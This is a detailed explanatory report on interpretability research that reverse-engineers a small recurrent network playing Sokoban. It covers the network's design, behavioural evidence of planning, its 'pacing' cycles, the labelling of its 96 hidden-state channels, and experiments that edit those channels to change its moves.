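# Reverse engineering a small reinforcement-learning network to understand how it plans

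## The game, the network and what counts as planning

Reverse engineering a neural network means using its weights and activations to work out which algorithm it runs. Researchers at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, have attempted this with a small network that learned to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error and appears to work out its pushes before making them. They wanted a network of this kind because one that plans internally may be choosing between possible futures by its own standard. Training does not guarantee that this standard matches the one its designers intended, so the designers would like to find the plan, and the goal behind it, in the network itself.

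Two groups have done most of the research. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the network this report calls the FAR.AI network and decoded its upcoming moves from its activations. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced much of that network's computation down to individual weights. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained and studied a second network of the same design, which this report calls the Cambridge network. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say the long-term aim is to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is.

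### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and open floor with an equal number of boxes and target squares. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if the next square is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so some mistakes cannot be undone. For example, a box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. If that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved, perhaps long before the last move.

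Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban, with no limit on board size, is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. The levels in this research are small enough for a conventional search program to solve, though Taufeeque and colleagues report that one level can take up to 15 minutes on one processor.

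Those levels come from Boxoban, a collection that DeepMind researchers released with *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the network's design. Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, which leaves 8×8 squares to play on. The "unfiltered" levels come straight from a random generator and can be difficult, though most are not. To make the "medium" and "hard" sets, the DeepMind team kept the generated levels that successively better-trained networks failed to solve. The FAR.AI network trained on 900,000 unfiltered levels and solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels but 76.6% of medium ones, so the harder sets leave far more room to measure how much planning ahead helps.

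The FAR.AI network lost 0.1 for every step, gained 1 for putting a box on a target, lost 1 for taking one off, and gained 10 for finishing the level. Solving a four-box level in 30 steps, the median length for the unfiltered training levels, without taking a box off a target returns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. If the agent instead places three boxes, jams the fourth in a corner and runs on to the 120-step limit used in testing, the return is 3 − 12 = −9, so one bad push can reduce the return by 20 points.

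Training also discounted future reward by 3% per step, so a bonus of 10 that was thirty steps away counted for only about 4. Like the step penalty, this favoured short solutions.

### Learning without a model of the game

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. In the "actor-critic" form used here, the network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each possible move, and the critic estimates the reward still to come. After a stretch of play, the training procedure compares the reward obtained with the critic's estimate. It then changes the weights to make the moves just taken more likely if the reward was higher than estimated, or less likely if it was lower. It also adjusts the critic to make its estimates more accurate.

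This procedure is called "model-free" because it gives the network neither the rules of Sokoban nor a simulator in which to try out a push. Model-based systems such as DeepMind's AlphaZero and its successor MuZero pick moves by running a hand-written tree search over a model. AlphaZero has the rules of chess built in, while MuZero learns a model of its environment. In reinforcement learning, "planning" ordinarily refers to this kind of search, so a model-free planner sounded close to a contradiction.

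Earlier researchers had tried networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm, with training filling in the details. Guez and colleagues used only standard components, and after a billion steps their network solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. An agent that rolls forward a learned model of the game (I2A) reached 84% in their re-run, below the 90% first reported for it under other conditions, and a tree-shaped network reached 57%. This comparison is not decisive evidence of planning, because a large ordinary image-processing network with no memory solved 96%, which shows that high scores on easy levels do not require a planner.

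### One move, step by step

The design is called Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). All the main experiments use DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs each one three times per move.

The network receives the board as a small colour image with one pixel per square. An encoder made of two convolutional layers turns the three colour values of each square into 32 numbers. Each layer computes a square's new values from a 4×4 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The encoder has no nonlinear step, so its two layers are equivalent to one linear filter, which makes the weights easier to interpret.

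The encoded board goes to all three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM, or long short-term memory, is a standard recurrent unit that carries a memory forward and controls it with multiplicative gates. In a ConvLSTM, the memory has the same layout as the board, and each layer here stores it as 32 grids of numbers called channels. Neighbouring squares influence one another through kernels, which are 3×3 grids of weights that each link one channel to another.

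One pass through the three layers is a tick. At each tick a layer takes in the encoded board, the fresh output of the layer below, and its own output from the tick before. The bottom layer has nothing below it and takes the top layer's previous output instead. From these inputs the layer computes four gates. The forget gate, for example, is

$$f = \sigma\left(K_{\text{board}} * e + K_{\text{below}} * h_{\text{below}} + K_{\text{own}} * h_{\text{old}} + b\right)$$

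Here $e$ is the encoded board, $h_{\text{below}}$ is the fresh output of the layer below, $h_{\text{old}}$ is the layer's own output from the tick before, the $K$ terms are kernels, $*$ stands for convolution, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The other three gates, $i$, $j$ and $o$, have the same form with their own weights, except that $i$ and $o$ use the function tanh, whose range is −1 to 1. The layer then updates its memory:

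$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j$$

$$h_{\text{new}} = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication square by square and channel by channel. In the first equation, $c$ is the cell state, the layer's internal store. The forget gate sets how much of the old store is kept. The layer then adds the product of $i$ and $j$, where $i$ is a positive or negative amount and $j$ sets how much of it is added. The second equation squashes the store and multiplies it by the output gate to produce the hidden state $h$, the part that other layers and later ticks receive.

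In a textbook LSTM, the output gate ranges from 0 to 1, so it can only scale the cell state's output. This network's output gate uses tanh, so it can also reverse the sign. The cell state carries less information than its name suggests. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with its average at the first tick of every move, performance fell by about 21%. Doing the same to the forget gate reduced performance by under 3%, while doing it to the hidden state $h$ or any of the other three gates left the network unable to solve a single level. Most of the information passed from one move to the next therefore travels through $h$, and later analysis labels its 96 channels, 32 in each layer.

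Before each move, the network runs three ticks of three layers, or nine layers in sequence. A 3×3 kernel reaches only one square in any direction, so the kernels alone can spread a signal three squares per tick and nine per move, and assembling a long, winding route may take more than one move's computation. A shortcut called pool-and-inject avoids this limit for information that is not tied to a place. It takes the average and the maximum of each channel over the whole board, combines them, and feeds the result back to every square at the next tick. Another input sheet marks the edge of the board with ones along the border and zeros inside.

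After the third tick, an output block flattens the top layer's hidden state into 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 numbers and feeds them to 256 units. It then uses the outputs of those units to compute the scores for the four moves and the critic's estimate.

The full network has 1,285,125 parameters. Nearly two thirds of them, about 0.8 million, are in the output block, which needs 819,200 weights to connect 3,200 numbers to 256 units. By the same arithmetic, the encoder has about 18,000 parameters and the three recurrent layers have about 446,000 in total. Any planning must happen mostly in the recurrent layers, because only they have a memory.

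### Two trained networks

The FAR.AI and Cambridge networks share the DRC(3,3) plan and the 32 channels per layer. They differ in most other particulars.

| | FAR.AI network | Cambridge network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 10×10 colour image, wall border included | 8×8 board without border, seven symbols for the state of a square |
| Possible actions | Four moves | Four moves or standing still |
| Encoder filters | 4×4 | 3×3 |
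| Pooled signal | One value per channel, the same on every square | Mixes all channels and can differ from square to square |
| Output block receives | Top layer's hidden state | Top layer's hidden state and the encoded board |
| Training | 2 billion steps | 250 million steps |
| Step penalty as published | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Main method of study | Probes, then channels and weights | Probes |

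Both groups trained with IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects play from many copies of the game at once, and both used the 900,000 unfiltered levels. With the smaller step penalty that Bush and colleagues list, the 30-step solution above would earn a return of 13.7 instead of 11, so extra steps reduced the Cambridge network's return less.

A finding that appears in both networks suggests an effect of the design and the task rather than of one training run. The eightfold difference in training is an obvious possible explanation for results that differ. The groups were not wholly independent, however, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author on both sides, and the FAR.AI team adapted some of its probes (simple classifiers that read a chosen fact from a network's activations) from the Cambridge work.

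### Plans, search and goals

Guez and colleagues judged planning by an agent's behaviour rather than its internal workings, an approach they called behaviourist. They expected an agent that plans to generalise across a huge range of situations, learn from modest amounts of data, and do better with more time to think. Their network did all three. But a large enough stock of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, and later researchers wanted definitions that refer to the network's internals.

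Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions. In their definition, a network causally represents a plan if a simple model, such as a linear probe, can read the future actions from the network's current state with sufficient accuracy, and if altering that state changes the network's later actions in the way the simple model predicts. The second condition matters because activations can carry information that the network never uses.

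Search, in the same paper, is something more. A search algorithm generates several possible plans, whole or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and selects the one with the highest value. The 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues breaks such an algorithm into four components: a representation of states, a transition model that gives the result of each action, a heuristic that determines which possibilities to explore next, and a value function that determines which plan to adopt at the end. A\*, the conventional search program that the FAR.AI team ran on the Boxoban levels, shows what a heuristic is. It adds up the distance from each box to its nearest target, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, and first explores the positions for which that sum plus the moves already made is smallest. (In looser usage, which also turns up in this literature, a heuristic is any rule of thumb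 that replaces looking ahead.)

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They note that this definition stays close to how classical AI and neuroscience use the word, and relaxes only reinforcement learning's usual requirement of an explicit world model.

Forming plans and acting on them correspond roughly to the FAR.AI team's causally represented plan. The evaluation condition is stricter, since a network could hold and follow a route without ever checking it, but it is weaker than a requirement to search. An agent that drafts one route, detects a wall across it and redraws it has evaluated a plan without comparing two plans and choosing the better one. The same network could therefore count as planning under the Cambridge conditions but not as searching under the FAR.AI definition.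 Whether it meets the stricter FAR.AI definition is still in dispute.

The stricter notion matters because of the term *mesa-optimizer*, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A training procedure is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, they call the training procedure the base optimizer and the network the mesa-optimizer. They use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level below rather than one level above.

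Each level has its own objective. For the Sokoban networks, the base objective is the expected return calculated above. The mesa-objective, if there is one, is whatever criterion the network uses to choose between plans, which no programmer specified. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent might learn to aim for doors or for red objects, and it would score the same in training either way. The difference would show only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. They call the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective *inner alignment*.

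"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by its internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is one. A bottle cap keeps water in very reliably, but the only optimizer involved is the person who designed it. Likewise, a perfect Sokoban score would not establish that a network is a mesa-optimizer, because that depends on the mechanism that produced the score.

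### Reading a circuit

In this field, studying a network's mechanism means finding circuits. A circuit is a set of channels, and the weights between them, that carries out one identifiable computation. Suppose the kernel from a channel to itself had a single large weight, on the left-hand neighbour. Activity on one square would then spread to the square on its right at the next tick, and to the one after that at the following tick. A researcher could predict this from the kernel's nine weights without running the network. The explanation can also be tested by removing the kernel, which should stop the spread if the explanation is right.

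The real task is more complicated because each recurrent layer has 8,192 such kernels leading from hidden-state channels into the four gates, and the gates multiply one another's effects. But the resulting explanation is more general. As Taufeeque and colleagues point out, a description of the weights applies to every input, whereas much of the detailed work on language models explains how a model handled a particular prompt.

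The Sokoban network, DRC(3,3), plays a game in which looking ahead matters, and it is small enough for people to inspect all 96 channels by hand. Researchers had already explained very small networks thoroughly, such as ones that do modular addition, but those tasks have little resemblance to pursuing a goal over dozens of steps. Language models are much larger. Even GPT-2 small, a modest one from 2019, has 124 million parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as DRC(3,3). Unlike language models, the Sokoban network also has a built-in map, because its memory has the shape of the board. This makes it unusually convenient to study, since a researcher can lay a channel over the level, apart from a shift of a square or two, and see which squares it marks.

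## Testing from behaviour whether the network plans

A behavioural test needs only the trained network and some levels. The experimenter chooses which boards the network sees and for how long, then records its moves. Guez and colleagues defended their behaviourist approach by asking whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a look-ahead planner almost perfectly.

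### Unseen levels and small training sets

A network that solves new Sokoban levels must work something out on the spot, because there are far too many positions to memorise. But new levels from the same generator resemble the old ones, and even the DeepMind team's large memoryless network solved nearly all of them. As a harder test, the team trained its networks on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven, on a grid of the same size. With seven boxes, the solve rate of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5%, while that of DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, fell by 18.5%. The solve rate of the model-based agent I2A had fallen by 34% in its designers' own version of the test. DRC(3,3) had evidently learned something general about pushing boxes, although rules that deal with one box at a time would also carry over to seven.

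Harder levels do not cleanly separate planners from other networks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own memoryless network, a ResNet with more than twice as many parameters as DRC(3,3). When each network solved 95.4% of unfiltered test levels, the ResNet solved 50.0% of medium levels and DRC(3,3) solved 47.9%. Later in training, when each solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels, DRC(3,3) solved 66.6% of medium levels and the ResNet solved 59.4%. Much of DRC(3,3)'s better record on hard levels therefore comes from being better at Sokoban in general.

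A network that plans should need less experience, on the argument that a game's rules are easier to learn than the value of every position. After 20 million steps, DRC(3,3) solved 80% of unfiltered test levels, against 25% for an ordinary convolutional network, 21% for I2A and 14% for the DeepMind team's ResNet. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, compared with 33.5% worse for DRC(1,1).

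Fast learning is weak evidence of look-ahead, though. I2A has built-in look-ahead but learned far more slowly, and a tree-shaped network designed for planning had solved only 1% of levels at the same stage. DRC(3,3) may have learned quickly because its memory is laid out like the board, which suits a game on a grid. When Guez and colleagues replaced that memory with a flat one, the network solved 74% of levels after a billion steps instead of 99%.

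They also varied how the network used nine layers of computation per move. DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times, did worse than DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once each, learned slowly at first but finished about even with DRC(3,3). When both were trained on medium levels, DRC(9,1) did better, with 94% against 91.5%. Good play therefore does not depend on repeating the same weights within a move, though DRC(9,1) still carries its memory from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues count even DRC(1,9)'s success on unseen levels, together with its gain from extra computation, as behavioural evidence of planning.

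### Extra time before the first move

The gain from extra computation is the stronger evidence of the two, because the experimenter can vary the computation time while keeping the network and the level the same. A fixed rule that maps a board to a move gives the same answer however long it runs, whereas a search can use the time to examine more possibilities. The experimenter shows the network the opening board several times and overrides its chosen move, so that its hidden state keeps changing while the board stays the same.

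Guez and colleagues inserted up to ten of these thinking steps and tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels. The solve rate rose by about 5%, while a network with a flat memory did not improve. Taufeeque and colleagues report in their 2024 paper on the FAR.AI network that six thinking steps let it solve an extra 4.7% of levels, and that the gain shrinks slightly as the number of steps rises to 16.

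Taufeeque and colleagues give the same figure in their 2025 paper, but there they credit the 4.7% to the DeepMind team and to showing the first image ten times. The DeepMind paper's text has only "about 5%", so the more exact number is probably FAR.AI's own. The figure is in percentage points, since it describes an additional share of all the levels tested. Adding it to the network's 76.6% on medium levels gives about 81%, a net gain of one in five of the levels that the network would otherwise fail.

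One of those levels shows how thinking steps can help the network solve a level it would otherwise fail. Without them, the network first pushes box A one square to the right. Then, while pushing box B to its target, it blocks box C from reaching its own, and it can no longer solve the level. After six thinking steps, the network delivers box B first, which leaves room for A and C. In another level, the thinking steps save the network a lot of wandering, and in a third they make it take a longer route than it would have taken without them.

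On levels that the network solves with six thinking steps but fails with none, it puts the first box on a target about four steps earlier in the failed runs than in the successful ones. The next two boxes also arrive earlier in the failed runs. The version of *Pacing Outside the Box* that the FAR.AI team posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes the network as "greedy by default". The step penalty and the discount both encourage this. Rushing does no harm on most levels, but on these it uses up space that another box needs.

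Taufeeque and colleagues accept that some of the effect comes from the forced wait preventing a disastrous push in the opening moves. But even without thinking steps, the first box took more than six steps on average to reach a target, so in many cases the network must have used the wait to find a better solution. They also found that levels needing more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), their summary of the work, adds that the fourth box reaches a target sooner on levels the network solves only with thinking steps. That comparison deserves little weight, because a run that fails the level never gets all four boxes onto targets.

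The levelling-off after six steps is harder to reconcile with an open-ended search. In the DeepMind experiments, DRC(9,1) solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes of evaluation. Levin Tree Search, a conventional program that used DRC(1,1) to suggest promising moves, solved 94% but took ten hours. Such a program keeps solving more levels when given more time, while the FAR.AI network soon stops benefiting. The solve rate is compatible with two explanations: the network's computation may converge on an answer and stay there, or training may not have prepared it for long waits.

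### Pacing

The FAR.AI network sometimes takes extra time on its own. On some levels the agent walks in a loop and returns to the same square without touching a box, which leaves the board unchanged. Each step reduces the total reward by 0.1 and delays every later reward. These loops could be a bad habit that training failed to remove. They could also help enough to make up for the lost reward, because the network runs three more ticks with every step.

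Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network on medium levels and collected 13,702 of these cycles, after merging any that overlapped. Most began within the first five steps of a level. Extra computation is most useful at the start, when the network has had little time to plan and still has every push to make. If the cycles were random slips, they would be spread more evenly over the game.

They then checked whether the cycles were related to the state of the plan, using a probe to read the network's intended box moves from its activations. They scored these readings against the moves that followed using F1, which reaches 100% only if the readings include every later move and no false ones. F1 was 51% when a cycle began and 68% where the network was not cycling. The plan was therefore poorer at the start of cycles, which would not be expected if the cycles were slips unrelated to planning.

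F1 rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. (An appendix figure in the same paper gives 1.40 and 0.84 for steps matched by their time in the game, which is nearly the same ratio.) Plans scored 51% during cycles and 68% outside them, leaving 49 and 32 points to gain, so in both cases the network closed about 2% of the remaining gap per step. On these figures, a pacing step is an ordinary step of computation taken when the plan has more room to improve.

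If the cycles serve to gain time, giving the network time in another way should make them unnecessary. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles, and about 60% for DRC(1,1), which also paces. In a closer test, whenever the network was about to walk a cycle of N steps, the team gave it N thinking steps instead. In 82% of cases, no cycle began in the next N steps. On at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it had made after the real cycle. A pause would not be expected to remove accidental detours, and the walking itself seems to contribute little, since standing still has much the same effect.

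The ResNet almost never walks in circles, which Taufeeque and colleagues take as a sign that their training is thorough enough to remove seriously harmful cycles. But training penalised loops much more heavily in the ResNet than in the recurrent network. The ResNet has no memory, so when it returns to an earlier position it receives exactly the same input as before and is liable to repeat the loop until time runs out. A loop can therefore make it fail the whole level, while the recurrent network loses a few tenths of a point and some discounted reward.

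All this makes it unlikely that the cycles are accidental, but they may come from the network switching between plans rather than from a strategy for gaining time. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one box and two equally good routes. The agent took three steps to the right, returned to where it had started and went left. A plan that flips between two routes would produce such a loop, and the extra computation would be a by-product. This would also explain why cycles come early, why they coincide with poor plans and why thinking steps remove them, since a plan that has had time to settle no longer flips. The network also does not appear to represent that it is in a cycle. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in one reached an F1 of 31%, against 12.8% for always answering "yes".

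The retraining experiment tests this more directly. The team retrained the network with a no-op, a move that leaves everything where it is and that carried a smaller penalty than an ordinary step. Learning to use this move would help a network that benefits from waiting, but not one that merely wavers between routes. The team concludes that training itself encourages the network to take extra time to compute. This supports the strategic interpretation of pacing in general, but it cannot show which of the 13,702 cycles in the original network gave it time to compute and which were changes of route.

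### Rules of thumb that also need time

A network that has learned to gain extra computation time does not necessarily use it to search. Suppose the network had learned never to push a box into a corridor that another box must use later. To apply this rule, it needs information about the far end of the corridor, and the 3×3 kernels carry that information at most nine squares per move. Extra steps would give the information time to arrive, so the network would play better without comparing any plans. Taufeeque and colleagues call this kind of rule a multi-step heuristic and say they cannot rule it out.

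They give two reasons to doubt that it is the main explanation. The pool-and-inject shortcut already carries signals across the board in a single tick, and the ResNet takes in a larger area in one pass yet plays worse. They rate this evidence as weak. The shortcut is the weaker of the two reasons because its signal does not include the obstacle's location.

If the network used its thinking steps to run a conventional search such as A\*, the levels that need many of these steps should also be the ones on which A\* expands many nodes, meaning positions that it examines and continues from. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such correlation, or at most a faint upward trend in the plotted data. But the node count depends on the heuristic as well as on the level. The heuristic in their A\* program ignores walls and allows two boxes to be matched to the same target, so it will misjudge some layouts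 that a network with better distance estimates might not. The result is therefore evidence against a close copy of this A\* program, but not against a search with another heuristic. It is equally consistent with a rule of thumb that spreads information slowly over the thinking steps. The two explanations differ in what the hidden state should contain during those steps. A search needs candidate plans and some way to compare them, while the rule needs only the information that has arrived so far.

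## Labelling every channel of the hidden state

A linear probe can show that a network's hidden state contains its upcoming pushes, but not which channels hold them or which weights put them there. For their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI trained a box-direction probe that combined 64 numbers per layer for each square, 32 from the hidden state and 32 from the cell state, into one score per direction. They needed smaller units to follow the computation, so in their 2025 paper they worked with single channels. They examined all 96 and gave 75 of them a role.

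They had also tried more automated methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of features with few active at once. These methods did not work well on this network. Inspecting the channels by eye probably worked better because each channel has the shape of the board, so a person can view it as a picture.

The preprint of the 2025 paper has two versions. The address ending in "v2" leads to the June 2025 version, while the address without a version number leads to the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The ICLR version is the one to follow.

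### Watching a channel and guessing its role

L1H17 is channel 17 of the hidden state (H) in layer 1. Layers and channels are both numbered from zero, so L0 is the bottom layer and L2 is the top. A researcher who overlays L1H17 on a level while the network plays sees a string of squares turn strongly negative, and the agent later pushes a box down from each of them. This suggests that L1H17 marks future downward pushes with a negative sign. L1H13 marks rightward pushes with a positive sign, so a label has to record the sign as well as the direction.

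Many channels are also offset from the level. A box's path may appear one square above the corridor it will travel along, so it seems to run through a wall. To correct this, the team fitted each channel's activations as a weighted sum of 17 board-shaped features. Five features describe the current board: the agent, the floor, boxes off target, boxes on target and empty targets. The other twelve describe future moves, with three for each direction. One marks the squares from which a box will move that way, another marks the squares from which the agent will, and the third covers the whole board if the agent's next move is in that direction.

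The team repeated the fit with the features shifted by up to two squares along each axis (25 positions) and kept the shift with the smallest error. They checked the result by eye and found it correct for all 96 channels. They list 25 channels as needing no shift and 70 as off by one square vertically, horizontally or both. The encoder's 4×4 filters may cause these offsets, since a filter with an even width has no centre square.

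The same fit provides a first test of the labels. For box-movement channels, the fitted activations had an average correlation of 66.4% with the real ones. When the team used only the five features of the current board, the correlation fell to 20.8%. Most of what these channels contain therefore concerns moves that the agent has not yet made. For the channels that mark targets, the current board alone gave 70.7%, against 76.7% with all the features, as one would expect of channels that mark visible objects. (The paper's text puts the current-board correlation below 20% for all channels, which its own table contradicts, but the contrast between the groups remains large.)

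Taufeeque and colleagues treat these correlations as lower bounds because their features are either on or off, while a channel's activity can build up gradually and can mark a route that the network later drops.

### What the 96 channels contain

The inventory has seven groups.

| Group | Channels | Where the channels are active |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in the channel's direction |
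| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in the channel's direction |
| Combined | 29 | Squares on planned paths, with several directions mixed |
| Grid-next-action | 4 | The agent's square, in the channel for its next move |
| Pooled-next-action | 4 | The whole board, in the channel for the agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent |
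| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Of the 20 box-movement channels, three stand for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. The rules of Sokoban don't favour any direction, so the uneven numbers are probably an accident of training. Nine of the 20 are in the bottom layer, seven in the middle and four in the top. All eight next-action channels are in the top layer, the only layer the output block reads.

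The network has several channels for each direction partly because kernels reach only one square at a time. With copies in different layers, a path can grow by several squares within one move. Some copies also cover moves further in the future than others.

The boundaries between the groups are loose. L2H17, for example, is in the combined group, although it responds mainly to targets and only secondarily to the squares where boxes will go. The combined channels had a correlation of 48.0% with the 17 features, compared with about 40% for the unlabelled channels. With the current board alone, the unlabelled channels reached only 15.5%. The team found no simple description for these channels, but many of them carry some information about future moves. They are a gap in the explanation, and the size of that gap depends on how one measures completeness.

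### Simplifying the equations

A label describes what a channel marks, but explaining how the network produces that activity requires reading the weights. The team made two simplifications to reduce this work.

One of them removes the encoder as a separate stage. Because the encoder has no nonlinear step, its two filters, $E_1$ and $E_2$, can merge with the kernel $K$ that connects the encoded board to a gate:

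$$K * (E_2 * (E_1 * x)) = (K * E_2 * E_1) * x$$

Here $x$ is the board image. Two 4×4 filters applied one after the other cover 7×7 squares, and the 3×3 kernel extends this to 9×9. Together they form a single filter that connects the three colours of the image directly to one gate of one channel. The equation omits constant terms, which merge in the same way, and is otherwise exact except near the edge of the board.

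Merging replaces the encoder's 32 intermediate values, which have no obvious meaning, with colours that represent objects. The agent is green, boxes are brown and targets are red, so a merged filter is a small colour picture of what it detects. Some filters respond to a target or the agent several squares away in a particular direction, and these filters affect how a path begins.

The other simplification concerns memory. In the ablations at the first tick of each move, averaging the cell state reduced performance by 21.28% and averaging the forget gate by 2.66%, against 100% for the hidden state or any other gate. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore treat the contribution of the old cell state as a constant, $\mu$, when they trace information from one move to the next:

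$$h_{\text{new}} \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$$

This equation is much easier to read. If the constant is small, the channel becomes positive when $i$ and $o$ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ.

The simplification loses about a fifth of the network's successes (21%), so the cell state must matter on some levels. The forget gate also has one clear use, in the grid-next-action channels, where it lets the signal for the next move build up.

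### Two plans for one square

The team used the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, to measure how far ahead each channel predicts. For a box-right channel, the AUC at 20 steps is the probability that the channel responds more strongly to a randomly chosen square from which a box will move right in 20 steps than to one from which a box will not. A channel with no information scores 50%, and one that always ranks the squares correctly scores 100%.

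Short-term channels score well for moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The next-action channels reach 100% for the coming move, but their scores drop quickly for later moves. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term, with at least one for each direction. Of the ten agent-movement channels, only L2H21, for moves to the right, is long-term. This is probably because the network can derive the agent's walking route from the box paths when needed, so storing the route far ahead is less useful.

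The separate long-term store lets the network plan paths that cross the same square twice. Suppose the agent must push a box right from a square now and push a box down from the same square fifteen moves later. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so only one direction stays active on a square. With only these channels, the plan to push right would erase the plan to push down. The long-term channels are not part of this inhibition, so they can hold the later push.

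When the first push is over, the second one has to move into the short-term channels. To see how this happens, Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the inputs to the short-term down channel L1H17 over squares where a box first moved right and later moved down. They found these steps:

1. Before the push to the right, the short-term right channel L0H9 is active on the square. It has a strong negative effect on the $j$ gate of L1H17, which keeps that gate nearly closed.
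2. The long-term down channel L0H14 is also active there. It feeds the $o$ gate of L1H17 the whole time, but with $j$ nearly closed this has little effect.
3. The agent pushes the box to the right. The new board image reaches the path channels through filters that detect the agent and the boxes, and these filters cancel the step that the agent has just carried out.
4. L0H9 is now silent on the square, so the $j$ gate of L1H17 opens and the downward push appears in the short-term plan.

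The transfer therefore happens when the earlier push disappears from the plan, however many moves that takes, and requires no clock or counter. For the same reason, an observer who looks only at the short-term channels could think that the network had just planned a push that it had already stored for some time.

### From the plan to a move

The network also has to convert a box's path into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it and walk down. The agent-down channel L1H18 therefore takes its input from the box-down channel L1H17, shifted up by one square.

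L1H17 is negative on the squares of its path, and the weights turn this into a positive value in L1H18. The kernels from L1H17 to the $i$ and $o$ gates of L1H18 are positive, so both gates become negative on those squares. The kernel to $j$ is negative, so the negative input opens that gate. With $j$ open, the two negative gates multiply to give a positive value.

The copied path covers only the squares from which the agent pushes. The agent also has to reach the box, and the agent-movement channels have their own kernels that extend a path between the agent and the place where pushing begins. When the two parts join, these channels contain a complete route, including the agent's next move.

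The top layer picks out that move over the three ticks. At the first tick, channel L2H27 marks the agent's position, which raises the forget gates of all four grid-next-action channels on that square. Each of these channels also receives the agent's path for its own direction, while the agent-movement channels for the other directions inhibit it. Some gates also subtract the box path from the agent path, which cancels most of the route and leaves activity on the agent's square. The grid-next-action channel for the coming move is therefore strongly active on that square at the second tick.

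At the third tick, the pool-and-inject shortcut takes the maximum of that channel over the board and spreads it to every square of the corresponding pooled-next-action channel. The output block then only has to detect which of the four pooled channels is active, without locating the agent. Although this block holds nearly two thirds of the network's parameters, it seems to add little to the choice of move.

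In this sequence, L2H27 marks the agent at the first tick and is the pooled-next-action channel for moving left at the third. What a channel represents can therefore depend on the tick, so a single label per channel is a simplification.

### Changing the move by editing channels

Correlations and AUC scores show that a channel predicts the agent's moves, but not that the network uses it to choose them. To test whether it does, Taufeeque and colleagues edited activations according to their labels and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended. They edited the next-action channels to try to make the agent take a randomly chosen move at any point in a level, and succeeded in 99.7% of cases for one of the two sets and 98.9% for the other.

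These high scores confirm the last steps of the route, but they are weak evidence about planning, because the next-action channels sit immediately before the output and any network that chooses moves must have something similar there. The results for the path channels are better evidence about the plan. Edits to the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and edits to the agent-movement channels worked in 53.2%. Editing both together worked in 88.1%, only slightly more often than editing the box-movement channels alone.

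The difference between the box and agent results is consistent with the route described above. The agent's path depends on the box paths, which the network copies into it again at later ticks. An edit to the box plan can therefore carry over to the agent's path, but an edit to the agent's path alone has to compete with a box plan that still favors the other direction.

Editing with the probes is a useful comparison because it requires no knowledge of individual channels. In the 2024 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations by the smallest amount that would raise a probe's score for the desired direction above a chosen threshold. Adding a fixed amount instead made the agent move at random. The best-case success rates, from 8,000 data points, were 82.5% with the box-direction probe and 20.7% with a similar probe for the agent's own moves. The averages, from 24,000 data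 points, were 49.3% and 7.1%.

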